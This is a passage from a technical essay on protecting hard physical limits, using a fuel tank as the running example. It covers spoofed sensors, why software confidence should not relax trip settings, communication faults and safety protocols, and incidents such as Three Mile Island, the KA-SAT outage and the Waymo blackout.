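At the tank, the trusted channel could be a float switch wired directly to the valve's power supply, with no network connection or software. It detects only whether the fuel has reached a set level, which is enough for the trip. If its error is also at most 0.05 m, it can be set at 9.885 m. An attacker who falsified every networked gauge could then stop deliveries but not overfill the tank. The switch would still need maintenance and proof tests.

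Some channels are neither fully trusted nor fully open to falsification. If an attacker can move a reading only by a limited amount, Al-Eryani treats that amount as additional noise. Suppose the hardware of the tank's gauge prevents anyone from shifting its reading by more than 0.20 m. With the normal error of 0.05 m, the reading could be 0.25 m too low, and the trip setting would become:

10.000 − 0.250 − 0.065 = 9.685 m

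This costs 20 cm of storage but keeps the hard limit without a trusted gauge.

A monitor that reads only messages from other programs has no trusted channel, so it cannot tolerate any falsified inputs. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five programs by how well their reports matched the other programs' predictions. When one program's report was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. But when all five reports followed correctly from falsified measurements, no score fell below 0.48, while the load rose to 35 times the limit.

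### The choice between safety and availability

Without enough trustworthy channels, an attacker can create two situations with identical readings, one safe and one not. The monitor must either intervene in both or ignore both. Al-Eryani compared several rules in a simulation of such an attack, with the limit set at a load of 1:

| Rule for handing control to the fallback | When it acted | Highest load |
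|---|---|---|
| Believe one possible state, which the attacker can select | Never | 52.9 |
| Act as soon as the possible states disagree | Step 5 | 0.228 |
| Act when any possible state is too close to the limit | Step 13 | 0.580 |
| The same, but using states from the start of the observation period | Step 18 | 18.5 |

The third rule is the best because it keeps the load within the limit and leaves the controller in charge longer than the second does. The fourth fails because it relies on out-of-date information. The load had already passed the limit at step 16, two steps before the fallback took over.

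Even with the third rule, the attacker can trigger the fallback at any time. At the tank, this interrupts deliveries, which the owner may be able to accept. On a power grid, it could disconnect generators all at once and cause a blackout, so the rule is suitable only where the fallback leads to a state that is actually safe.

### Truthful reports of conditions the attacker caused

An attacker with many phones can create real traffic in one cell without falsifying any measurements. The phones will report the traffic accurately, so checks on the origin and integrity of the data will all pass. The theorems about false channels do not cover this case, because the monitor receives the true load.

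Al-Eryani simulated this attack separately. The fallback kept the network within its limits when the attacker added up to 2 sessions per period, but not when the attacker added 5. The monitor intervened correctly in both cases, but the fallback did not have enough capacity for the extra load of 5 sessions.

The equivalent at the tank would be someone increasing the flow in the pipeline, which can make a trip at 9.885 m too late even if the gauge is accurate. Better sensors cannot solve this, so either the trip setting has to allow for the higher flow or a physical restriction in the pipe has to limit it.

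### What the guarantees assume

These results require an accurate model. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples from the simulated network, with an error of only about 0.14%. Applied to this model, the standard test indicated that the monitor could tolerate three false channels, when the true number was one. Some differences between states that were invisible in the simulated network were just visible in the fitted model, by amounts far too small to measure in practice. Requiring a minimum visible difference restored the correct answer.

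Attackers also need an accurate model of the plant to keep false readings from being detected. The false readings left detectable traces in 92% of trials when the attackers' model was off by 1%, and in 76% when it was off by 0.5%. Keeping details of the plant secret therefore gives some protection, but not enough to rely on.

Noise also weakens the guarantees. For noise of limited size, Al-Eryani proves that the third rule in the table still keeps the limit, but it avoids unnecessary interventions only if:

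γ ≥ 2v / (τ − τ₀)

Here v is the largest total noise over the observation period, τ₀ is the highest load at which the monitor should leave the controller alone, and τ is the load at which it intervenes. γ measures how clearly a difference in the limited quantity shows up in the remaining channels after the worst 2q are removed. In the example, γ was 0.913, τ₀ was 0.20 and τ was 0.30. Noise of 0.03 makes the right-hand side 0.6, which is acceptable. Noise of 0.1 makes it 2.0, and the monitor may intervene when nothing is wrong.

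Tan and colleagues' faster method does not account for noise, which they leave to future work. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) extends the approach of checking every possible state to flight control with bounded noise, and *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) covers nonlinear plants.

The hardest assumption to check is the maximum number of false sensors. If two of the three thermometers falsely show 80 °C, the majority rule will give 80 °C. Engineers can't measure this number the way they measure a failure rate, because it depends on how an attacker might get in. A single intrusion may compromise three gauges that share a password or a maintenance laptop, so for this purpose they count as one.

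Most of the theorems also assume that the same sensors stay false throughout. An attacker who switches between sensors can falsify every one of them at some point, and Al-Eryani reports that this defeats some systems that would withstand an attack on a fixed set. The median of the tank's three gauges does not depend on this assumption, because it uses only the latest reading from each. It stays within 50 mm of the true level as long as no more than one gauge is false at a time.

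## Software confidence and physical measurement

Control software often estimates a tank's level and reports a confidence figure for that estimate. Using this figure to justify a higher trip setting can cause an overflow. The example tank's trip setting of 9.885 m allows for a gauge error of 5 cm. If the software calculates a 99.9% probability that the error is at most 1 cm, the owner might raise the setting to 9.925 m, which would let each delivery run 40 seconds longer. But if the gauge did read 5 cm too low, the trip would start at a true level of 9.975 m, and the tank would overflow because the level would have to reach 10.04 m before the valve closed.

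Confidence is a number that software assigns to an estimate or decision to indicate how reliable it should be. It may be a score between 0 and 1, or an estimator variance, which is the predicted average squared error of the estimate. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of the error. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 900 of every 1,000 judgements with 90% confidence are correct. Good calibration across many judgements does not guarantee that any particular one is correct.

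In a physical measurement, the quantity being measured acts on the instrument, as when fuel lifts a float. A model's confidence has no such link to the physical system. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, describes confidence as a property of the model's internal computation, which does not show that a physical action is safe.

### The variance of a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is a widely used estimator that combines a model's prediction with each new reading, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance. For a single quantity it works like this:

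- K = P / (P + R)
- new estimate = prediction + K · (reading − prediction)
- new variance = (1 − K) · P

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor. Suppose both are 1 cm² and the model predicts a level of 9.0 m. K is then 0.5, and the new variance is 0.5 cm². If the gauge reads 9.0 m, the estimate is 9.0 m. If the gauge reads 2.0 m, the estimate is 5.5 m. The variance is the same in both cases because the reading appears only in the second line, so an engineer could calculate all of this filter's variances before the tank was built. In the second case, the filter outputs a level of 5.5 m with a standard deviation of 7 mm, although the prediction and the reading are each 3.5 m away from that estimate.

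The variance is correct if the filter's assumptions hold. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) lists them: the errors are independent, follow a bell curve centred on zero and have known variances. It also gives an example in which outliers cause abrupt, long-lasting deviations in the estimate.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes a separate check that squares the gap between reading and prediction and divides it by the variance expected for that gap, which here is P + R. For the reading of 2.0 m, the result is 700²/2 = 245,000. If the model were correct, the result would exceed 6.6 only one time in a hundred, so the software should reject the reading. If a sensor keeps failing the test, the textbook suggests raising its R so that the filter gives it less weight, or having the filter also estimate the sensor's bias. In *Predictively-Oriented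 Kalman Filtering* (2026), the filter itself responds in a similar way, by increasing its variance when an outlier arrives.

These remedies work only when the gap is large, and some faults never produce a large gap. Suppose the gauge sticks while the tank fills, and P returns to 1 before each reading. Every second the model adds 1 mm to the estimate, and the filter then moves it halfway back to the stuck reading. The gap settles at 2 mm and the test result at 0.02, which looks like excellent agreement. The filter keeps reporting an almost constant level, with a standard deviation of 7 mm, until the tank overflows. Averaging the test results over time, as the textbook also recommends, could expose this fault, because healthy readings give an average of about 1.

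### Classifier scores

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, for example by labelling camera images of the tank "normal" or "too full". It usually gives each label a score, and the scores add up to 1. A label with a score of 0.99 is not necessarily correct 99 times in 100, so engineers adjust the scores using examples with known answers. The adjustment is reliable only while new data resemble those examples.

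Suppose 1 image in 100 in the calibration data shows a dangerous level, and the classifier gives a new image a 2% probability of danger. Later the gauge becomes unreliable, and 1 image in 5 shows a dangerous level. The overall odds of danger rise from 1:99 to 1:4, a factor of about 25. The odds for this image rise by the same factor, so its correct probability is now 34%. The classifier still gives 2% because the image looks the same. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast decision models, changes in the data generally damage calibration sooner than they damage accuracy.

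Software can correct for some of this. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) describes a system that adjusts its confidence when a camera image looks unusual. The system had 37% less calibration error than the best alternative when tested on a small physical model car under four kinds of disturbance absent from its training. But some error remained, and nobody can list in advance every disturbance a plant will meet.

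### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set or range of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For the tank, engineers could collect 99 past cases in which they know both the software's estimate and the true level, and rank the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 0.03 m, the software reports each new level as its estimate plus or minus 0.03 m.

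The guarantee assumes that the new case arises in the same way as the old ones, so that they could swap places without changing any probability. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The new case's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the smallest 90 and therefore no larger than 0.03 m. This holds even if the software's model is poor, although the range will then be wide.

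A stuck gauge breaks this condition. After ten minutes of filling, the error is 0.6 m, but the stated range is still ±0.03 m. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes such violations as "all too common". The 90% is also an average over all cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the guarantee held on matching data but failed when the mix of categories changed, because the method does not guarantee coverage within each category. If the tank is nearly full in 5% of cases, the range could miss the true level in all of those cases and still contain it in 90% of cases overall.

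*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that the guarantee can fail completely. Six language models classified network traffic as normal or as some type of attack, and then identified the variant of the attack. On traffic from the same source as the calibration data, the models' sets contained the true answers to both questions 92.7% of the time on average, against a target of 90%. Li then applied classifiers calibrated on one data set to traffic from another. In all 12 combinations, the sets missed the true answer 100% of the time, even where the model's top choice was right in 78% of cases. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty. The correct label often had the highest score, but that score was too low to pass the threshold from the old data. Software can detect an empty set and treat it as a reason to stop.

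An attacker will try to avoid triggering a warning. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that changes too small for a person to notice can break exchangeability and produce prediction sets that look certain but are wrong. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested a partial defence, calibrating on images that had already been attacked. With a 90% target, the sets contained the true label 88% to 92% of the time for a range of attack strengths around the one used in calibration. Stronger attacks lowered that rate further, and the defender has to guess the strength before the attacker chooses it.

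### Three Mile Island

People can make the same mistake with a simple indicator light. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opened as it should when the pressure rose, but failed to close when the pressure fell. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

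An emergency system began injecting water automatically, and would have prevented the damage to the core even with the valve stuck open. But the operators cut its flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They were watching the water level in the pressurizer, which regulates the cooling system's pressure, and feared that the system was filling up completely. In fact the reactor was losing water. Much of the core was above the water for long periods and suffered severe damage.

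The President's Commission notes that the plant had added the light because the relief valve had stuck open a year earlier, so the fix for the first failure helped to hide the second. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant had made the same mistake in 1977, when a relief valve stuck open for about 20 minutes and they interfered with the water injection, apparently because of the level in the pressurizer. That reactor was running at only 9% of its power, and there were no serious consequences.

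### Commanded, reported, inferred and measured values

"The valve is closed" can rest on four kinds of evidence, and a control-room screen may present them all in the same way.

| Value | At the tank | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | The controller has ordered the valve to close | The valve jams |
| Reported | The valve's own computer sends the message "closed" | The message repeats the command, or is old or false |
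| Inferred | Pressure has risen in the pipeline, so software concludes that the valve has closed | Something else is blocking the pipe |
| Measured | A switch on the valve's stem shows that it has moved to the closed position | The switch fails, or the stem has broken |

The light at Three Mile Island showed a commanded value, the signal sent to close a valve. The pressurizer's level was measured, but the operators used it to infer the amount of water in the whole system. A label such as "closing signal sent" would have described the light correctly and given the operators a reason to check whether the valve had closed.

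A value can also change category as it moves through the plant. The tank's gauge measures a level, its transmitter reports it, and the Kalman filter turns it into an inference. Downstream software must distinguish measurements, reports and inferences because each requires a different check.

### Why confidence should not relax a limit

The argument has four steps:

1. Whether the tank overflows depends on the actual level, whatever the software calculates.
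2. Confidence can be high when the estimate of that level is badly wrong.
3. Confidence alone can't reveal this, because the same data and the same model produce both the estimate and the confidence.
4. A rule that relaxes the limit at high confidence removes the safety margin in exactly the cases where a confident error needs it.

If all four are true, no degree of confidence justifies moving the trip setting closer to the hard limit. Step 1 follows from the definition of a hard limit, and the stuck gauge and Li's experiment support step 2. Step 3 allows independent checks, such as comparing the level with the flow into the tank, but any extra assurance then comes from the check. Step 4 also requires weighing the harm of an overflow against the extra storage. Someone who thought an overflow trivial might accept the risk for 4 cm of storage, but would have no reason to treat 10.0 m as a hard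 limit.

### Sensors also infer

One objection is that no instrument measures the plant's state directly. Even the tank's pressure gauge relies on an assumed fuel density. After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required direct indication of relief and safety valve positions, a requirement that appears in its *References and Guidance*. One technique that EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, evaluated for this purpose was to attach a sensitive microphone to the valve or a nearby pipe and infer the valve's position from the sound of escaping steam.

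The objection is correct, so there is no sharp line between measuring and inferring. The two still differ in how they can be tested. Someone can lower a tape into the tank, compare it with the gauge at many levels and record the largest error. The 0.05 m allowance comes from such a comparison and does not change with the software's confidence. Proof tests can then show whether the gauge still works.

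A hard limit may depend on an inference if people have tested that inference independently and under the conditions in which it has to work. Testing under those conditions matters because the pressurizer's level was a good guide to how much water was in the reactor during normal operation, but not during the leak.

### When the model is right and the sensor is wrong

Always trusting the sensor over the model would be a bad rule, because sensors sometimes fail while the model remains sound. When ice affected the probes on Air France Flight 447, for example, the known pitch and thrust settings were still valid.

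At the tank, the software can treat the model as a second gauge and act on the higher of the two levels. The model can then close the valve when the gauge reads a safe level, but it can't keep the valve open when the gauge reads too high. The valve closes if the gauge reads 9.0 m and the model calculates 9.9 m from the flow, and it also closes if the gauge reads 9.9 m and the model calculates 6.0 m.

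An owner who wants to continue a delivery without a gauge can use the flow calculation in its place, with its own tested error. If the starting level was uncertain by 0.05 m, and the flow meter's error of 1% adds another 0.05 m over a rise of 5 m, the trip setting becomes:

10.000 − 0.100 − 0.065 = 9.835 m

This reduces storage by 5 cm and requires that no fuel enters by another route. The calculation may replace the gauge because engineers know its maximum error.

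### Limits that can only be computed

The hardest objection concerns quantities that no instrument can measure in time, or at all. Water cools a reactor's fuel rods partly by boiling on their surface. If a rod gives off too much heat, a film of steam covers it and reduces the cooling, and the rod may fail. Engineers track the ratio of the heat flow at which this film would form to the actual heat flow. The ratio must stay above a minimum at the worst point in the core, which no sensor can observe directly.

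Some reactors therefore have computers that calculate the ratio and trip the reactor if it falls too low. According to Combustion Engineering's *Functional Design Requirement for a Core Protection Calculator* (1985), the inputs include pump speeds, water temperature and pressure, neutron readings from outside the core, and control rod positions.

To qualify such a calculation, designers must show with 95% confidence that there is at least a 95% probability of the hottest rod avoiding the film. The two percentages have different meanings. The probability concerns the rod, and the confidence allows for the limited number of experiments. In the simplest case, 59 independent tests without a failure would be enough, because a method that succeeded less than 95% of the time would pass all 59 with a probability below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. NRC's *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007), a guide for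 the regulator's reviewers, adds further conditions:

- Designers identify the origin of every uncertainty, whether in manufacture, measurement or computation, and explain how they combined them.
- The formulas stay within the range of conditions for which experiments have validated them.
- Measurements in large test assemblies or working reactors confirm the computer codes.
- Known problems, such as rods that bend, carry a fixed penalty.

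The computer also has to detect when its calculation no longer applies. Combustion Engineering's design trips the reactor if core conditions leave the range that engineers have analysed, and also after a division by zero, a memory error or a missed deadline. Its outputs stay tripped until start-up is complete. Where two other computers supply corrections for misaligned control rods, the computer chooses conservative values from the two sets. An ordinary image classifier, by contrast, produces a score for any image.

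This 95% confidence applies to the method as a whole. People establish it from experiments before the reactor runs, a regulator reviews it, and the software can't raise it during operation. Computed limits therefore fit the revised argument, but they can cause unnecessary trips. Redundancy reduces the effect of single faults, and a Korean system described by Nuclear Plant Journal (2014) has four independent channels, two of which must agree on a trip. Even so, *Concept Development of Core Protection Calculator with Trip Avoidance Function* (Nascimento and Jung) reports that most trips related to core protection in Korean plants resulted from miscalculations or failed components, when the fuel was not close to the boiling limit.

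Power grids also have limits of this kind. Operators need to know whether losing any one line would overload another, and they can't disconnect each line to find out. A full calculation for every possible loss takes too long to repeat after each change, so operators use a fast approximation to decide which cases to skip. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) compared ways of making that decision on public model grids. The target was for at most 15% of the skipped cases to involve an overload. The table gives the results for the largest grid, with 1,354 connection points, after a controller had moved it into unfamiliar conditions.

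| Rule for skipping a case | Skipped cases with an overload | Cases needing a full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The approximation predicts no overload | 33.5% | 1% |
| The same, with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| The score is below a threshold set from past data | 67.1% | Almost none |
| The same kind of threshold, set from a fresh random audit | 1.1% | 47% |

The margin made no difference because the approximation had large errors in many cases. The audit runs the full calculation on a random sample each time. If 15 sampled cases from the group to be skipped show no overload, the true overload rate in that group is below 15% with 90% confidence, since 0.85¹⁵ is about 0.087. When the approximation gets worse, the audit finds more overloads and the software skips fewer cases. In another test, on a smaller grid under heavy stress, 84% of cases needed a full calculation.

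Manoharan's guarantee still permits some overloads among the skipped cases, so it can't enforce a hard limit by itself. The paper recommends full checks wherever policy requires them. The guarantee also assumes the full calculation is correct, and it covers only overheated lines, not voltage.

### The asymmetric rule

One way to use confidence without relying on it is an asymmetric rule: low confidence may tighten operation, but high confidence may not loosen the limit. For the tank:

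trip setting = the lower of 9.885 and (10.000 − 0.065 − e)

Here e is the software's current estimate, in metres, of the largest gauge error. If e is 0.01, the setting stays at 9.885 m. If e rises to 0.20, the setting falls to 9.735 m. When e falls back to 0.01, the setting returns to 9.885 m, but it never goes higher. So if the software underestimates the error, the tank is no worse protected than it would be without the software, and if it overestimates the error, it wastes storage.

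Nuclear plants have a comparable arrangement. NRC's training manual *Core Operating Limit Supervisory System (COLSS)* (2008) describes two systems that calculate the fuel's margins. The trip computers have to be fast and reliable, so engineers bias their results towards caution. The other system is slower and more accurate but uses less reliable inputs, and it can only raise alarms. While it works, operators can run the reactor at a higher power than the trip computers' figures would allow. This brings the reactor closer to the trip but never changes the trip itself. If the slower system fails, operators have to use the most restrictive of the trip computers' figures, which will probably mean running below full power.

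At the tank, never using the extra 4 cm loses 0.8% of a 5 m delivery. If the software also lowers the setting by 15 cm in one delivery out of 20, the average loss rises by another 0.15 percentage points. The loss is larger if the software often assigns low confidence to good readings, or if an attacker causes it to.

The rule applies only where tightening leads towards a safe state, as closing the tank's valve does. It adds protection only if the measure of confidence falls when something is wrong. The variance of a standard Kalman filter fails this second condition, while Li's empty sets meet it. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a failure detector for robots that gives no guarantee when its calibration data can't support one. Its guarantees don't formally extend to unfamiliar tasks, but software can treat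 a missing guarantee as low confidence.

The tank's owner can still gain the extra 4 cm by installing a better gauge. If tests against the actual level show that its error never exceeds 0.01 m, engineers can raise the trip setting to 9.925 m through the normal change-approval process.

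## Lost, late and stale communications

An accurate gauge can protect the example tank only if its readings reach the trip and the trip's command reaches the valve. A short cable rarely causes trouble, but many sites depend on shared networks, radio or satellites, which lose some messages, delay others and occasionally stop working for weeks.

### Faults and defences

*Industrial communication networks* (IEC 61784-3, 2024), the standard for safety messages on industrial networks, lists eight kinds of communication error. The table groups them by their effect at the tank and adds staleness.

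| Fault | At the tank | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A reading never arrives | Sequence number and time limit |
| Delay | A reading arrives 40 seconds late | Time limit with acknowledgement |
| Reordering or repetition | An old reading of 9.6 m arrives after a newer one of 9.7 m | Sequence number |
| Corruption | Electrical interference turns 9.8 m into 1.8 m | Checksum |
| Wrong sender | The reading belongs to the tank next door | Sender identity |
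| Staleness | A punctual message contains an old reading | Time stamp from the moment of measurement |

A sequence number goes up by one with each message, so the receiver can detect a lost message by a gap in the numbers and an old message by a number lower than the last. No numbers arrive over a dead link, so to detect one the receiver needs a watchdog timer that restarts with each valid message.

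A watchdog alone can miss a delay that grows slowly. Suppose the gauge sends a reading every second, but a congested relay forwards one only every 1.1 seconds. A two-second watchdog never times out, yet after 11 minutes the readings that arrive are a minute old. A queue can't build up if the sender waits for the receiver to acknowledge each message before sending the next.

A stale reading can pass all of these checks. If the gauge's transmitter loses contact with the float but keeps sending 9.0 m every second with a new sequence number, each message is valid and on time. The time stamp therefore has to come from the part that makes the measurement. Programs that store the reading must also track its age, or a screen will keep showing the last value after the link fails.

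### The black channel

IEC 61784-3 treats the network as a black channel, meaning a communication system containing parts that nobody has shown to meet IEC 61508. Safety software at each end does all the checking, without assuming that anything in between works correctly. This avoids the expense of proving that every switch, cable and radio meets a safety standard, and of proving it again after each replacement.

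PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains a widely used protocol of this kind. A PROFIsafe message has three fields: the process data, a byte of control or status information, and a 32-bit checksum, which is a number that the sender calculates from the message's contents. Suppose the protocol carries commands from a safety controller to the tank's inlet valve:

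1. The controller and the valve's electronics share a codename that is unique on the network. Each uses it to start a number generator, and both generators produce the same sequence.
2. For each message, the controller takes the next number in the sequence and includes it in the checksum calculation. It sends the checksum but not the number.
3. The valve's electronics take the next number from their own generator and repeat the calculation. If the checksums match, they accept the command and restart their watchdog.

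A damaged message, an old one or one meant for another valve will almost certainly give the wrong checksum. A missing or late message causes the watchdog timer to expire. After an error, PROFIsafe replaces the process data with zeros, which at the tank would cut the power and let the spring close the valve. Some equipment, such as a burner's fan, may be safer running, so PROFIsafe can also command a device to enter its own safe state. Normal operation usually can't resume until a person acknowledges the fault.

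A randomly scrambled message would match a 32-bit checksum about once in 4.3 billion attempts. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, its PROFIsafe protocol contributes fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour on any network. That is under 1% of the total allowed for a SIL 3 safety function, leaving the rest for the sensor, logic and valve.

Engineers also need to know the longest time that a safety signal can take. For PROFIsafe they add up the worst-case delays of all the parts, then assume that one part fails at the worst moment and its watchdog has to run out:

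response time = sum of worst-case delays + largest value of (watchdog time − worst-case delay)

The response time determines how far a light curtain must be from the press it guards. A hand moves at up to 2 m/s, so a response time of 0.1 seconds requires a distance of at least 0.2 m.

A shorter watchdog time reduces this distance but makes spurious trips more likely on a poor network.

The protocol covers only transmission errors, so it can't correct a gauge that measures the wrong level. A checksum also doesn't stop an intruder, because anyone who knows the formula and its inputs can calculate a valid one. PROFIsafe networks therefore must be inside protected zones behind security gateways. IEC 61784-3 sets no security requirements and refers readers to the IEC 62443 series.

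### Stop orders and expiring permissions

A control centre can stop a distant machine by sending a stop order or by no longer renewing its temporary permission to run. If the link fails, a stop order can't reach the machine, which keeps running, but a machine that needs permission stops when its permission expires. A heartbeat is a regular message that shows a link is working.

Railways give each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a stated point. On lines with radio signalling, the control centre sends the authority to a computer on the train, which brakes in time to stop at that point unless an extension arrives. At the braking rate of 0.5 m/s² used earlier, a train travelling at 30 m/s needs 900 m to stop. If its authority ends 5 km ahead when the radio fails, it can continue for 4.1 km before braking to a stop at that point.

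This is safe only while the track stays clear. If a tree falls 2 km ahead of the train, the centre has to shorten the authority, and that message, like any stop order, needs a working link. A limit on how long the train may run without a message gives some protection. Suppose the limit is 60 seconds and the radio fails just as the tree falls. The train covers 1,800 m before it brakes and another 900 m while braking, so it hits the tree. With a 20-second limit, it stops after 1,500 m, but every radio gap longer than 20 seconds also stops a train, possibly in a tunnel.

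The time limit on a permission has to run from when the centre issues it. Otherwise, if the message spent 40 seconds in a queue, the train could act on the permission for 40 seconds too long. The centre must also allow for the train's clock running slow.

### The two-generals result

Before the centre gives part of the track to another train, it must check that the first train has accepted a shorter authority. The train can send a confirmation, but that may get lost too. The train could ask the centre to acknowledge the confirmation, but the acknowledgement may also get lost, and so on without end.

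Computer scientists describe this as the problem of two generals camped on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The generals want a procedure that meets three conditions:

1. Both attack or neither does, whichever messengers get through.
2. They attack if every messenger gets through.
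3. They don't attack if no messenger gets through.

No such procedure exists. The proof starts from the case in which every messenger arrives and both generals attack. If the enemy captures only the last messenger, the general who sent him sees exactly the same events and still attacks. By the first condition, the other general must attack as well. The same reasoning applies as the enemy captures each earlier messenger as well, until no messenger arrives and both generals still attack. This breaks the third condition.

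Sending more messengers makes a failure less likely but can't rule it out. If the enemy captures one messenger in ten at random, the chance of losing all six is one in a million. But if six copies of a message are sent over the same radio link, all six are lost if the link fails.

The railway avoids the problem because the two sides don't have to act together. The centre keeps the track reserved until it receives the train's confirmation. If none arrives, it waits until the old authority must have expired and the train has had time to stop. A lost confirmation leaves the track empty for longer than necessary but doesn't cause a collision. An authority that limits only distance might never expire, so the centre would have to keep the whole section reserved.

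A hard limit should therefore not depend on agreement across a link that can fail. The sensor, the decision and the actuator that keep the limit must all be on the same side of the link. Equipment at the tank site has to measure the level, decide when to trip, and close the valve, as the board that investigated Buncefield also concluded. A remote centre can still schedule deliveries, lower the target or withhold permission to start.

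Closing the valve may raise the pressure in the pipeline if a distant pump keeps running. The valve can't stay open until the pumping station confirms that the pump has stopped, so the pipeline needs its own local protection, such as a relief valve or a pump that trips on high pressure.

### The cost of waiting for the link

Suppose the tank's owner moves the trip's logic to a remote control room. The valve's own computer closes the valve if it hears nothing for 600 seconds, a long timeout chosen because the radio often drops out for several minutes. In the worst case, the link fails just before the gauge reaches the trip setting. The level then rises another 600 mm before the timeout ends, on top of the usual allowances for the gauge and the response:

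10.000 − 0.050 − 0.600 − 0.065 = 9.285 m

A local trip could stay at 9.885 m, so the remote trip reduces usable storage by 60 cm on every delivery, even when the link works. Shortening the timeout to 60 seconds would raise the remote setting to 9.825 m, but any communication gap longer than that would interrupt a delivery. A better arrangement is to keep the 600-second timeout for ordinary remote control and use a local trip at the tank.

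### While the link is down

The machine also needs a rule for the time between losing the link and regaining it.

| Response | At the tank | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | The valve stays open or shut | The last command leads towards a limit and nothing local will intervene |
| Fall back to a preset | The valve admits a quarter of the normal flow | The preset doesn't suit present conditions |
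| Reduce | The flow halves | The plant is still approaching its limit, only more slowly |
| Stop | The valve closes | Other people need the service, or many machines stop together |

If the valve is open and the level is 9.0 m, holding the last command makes the tank overflow in just under 17 minutes. Halving the flow extends this to 33 minutes, and using the preset extends it to 67. An outage of unknown length could outlast any of these times, so all three options need a local trip. A trip at 9.885 m makes them all safe for the tank, and the owner can then choose whichever causes the least disruption.

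For a tank whose pipeline can divert its fuel, the simplest rule is to stop at once, but many communication gaps last only a few seconds. The owner could instead move from hold to stop through the stages described earlier as the gap lengthens.

When a link is restored, it can deliver old commands that are no longer safe. A command to open the valve may have waited in a queue for ten minutes while another command or a local operator changed the state of the tank. The receiver should discard commands that are too old, and the control room should check the current level before sending new ones.

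### Wind turbines without a satellite link

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack on the KA-SAT satellite network cut off tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The network served 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon, with a total capacity of about 11 GW. Viasat, the network's owner, reports in its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) that it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March.

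Enercon could no longer monitor or control these turbines remotely as normal, but they kept producing electricity. The company said in a statement published by Evwind that the turbines operated in automatic mode and could regulate themselves. Euronews (2022) reported that Germany's cyber security agency expected no effect on grid stability because grid operators had redundant means of communication.

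If the turbines had used permissions that expired without the satellite link, they would have stopped, removing 11 GW from the grid if they were at full output. Viasat saw most of the modems drop out over about 45 minutes, so turbines with identical timeouts would have stopped over a similar period. That is less abrupt than the losses in Spain but still a serious problem for a grid. Continuing to run was safer because each turbine had its own controls on site.

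Turbines should not run indefinitely without remote monitoring, because a developing fault is more likely to go unnoticed until local protection stops the turbine or a technician visits. It took almost eight weeks to reconnect more than 95% of the affected turbines, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Modern Power Systems reported that many wind farms had no backup link, that some regained contact over mobile networks, and that Enercon was preparing kits to retrofit mobile connections. A second link helps only if it doesn't depend on the same equipment as the first. In the attacks on Polish energy sites, which the next section covers, the targets included on-site computers.

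### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

Even when a link works, an answer can arrive too late if the other end is slow to respond. In December 2025 a blackout hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed.

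The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage. The cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and in some cases the late answers added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in groups.

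Simple arithmetic shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 50 remote staff can each answer two requests a minute, or 100 in total. They can keep up with 90 requests a minute. At 130 a minute, the queue grows by 30 every minute. After 20 minutes it contains 600 requests, and the next car has to wait six minutes. (These figures are invented, since Waymo has not given the numbers of requests or staff in its account.)

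Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, criticised the fallback itself. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he wrote that the cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes, and that some blocked others. He had argued for four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard, so that stopping anywhere would not qualify. In his view, a car that stops to wait for help in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs in level 3 of the usual classification of automated vehicles. Level 3 relies on a person to take over when the system asks, whereas a level 4 vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition without one.

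Smith also suggested, as speculation, that the outage might have cut the cars' wireless links, that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests. The third explanation is closest to the account Waymo then published, though a backlog can also form in a well-run queue if there are too few staff. Because some cars blocked others, the order in which staff answered requests would have mattered as well as the number they answered.

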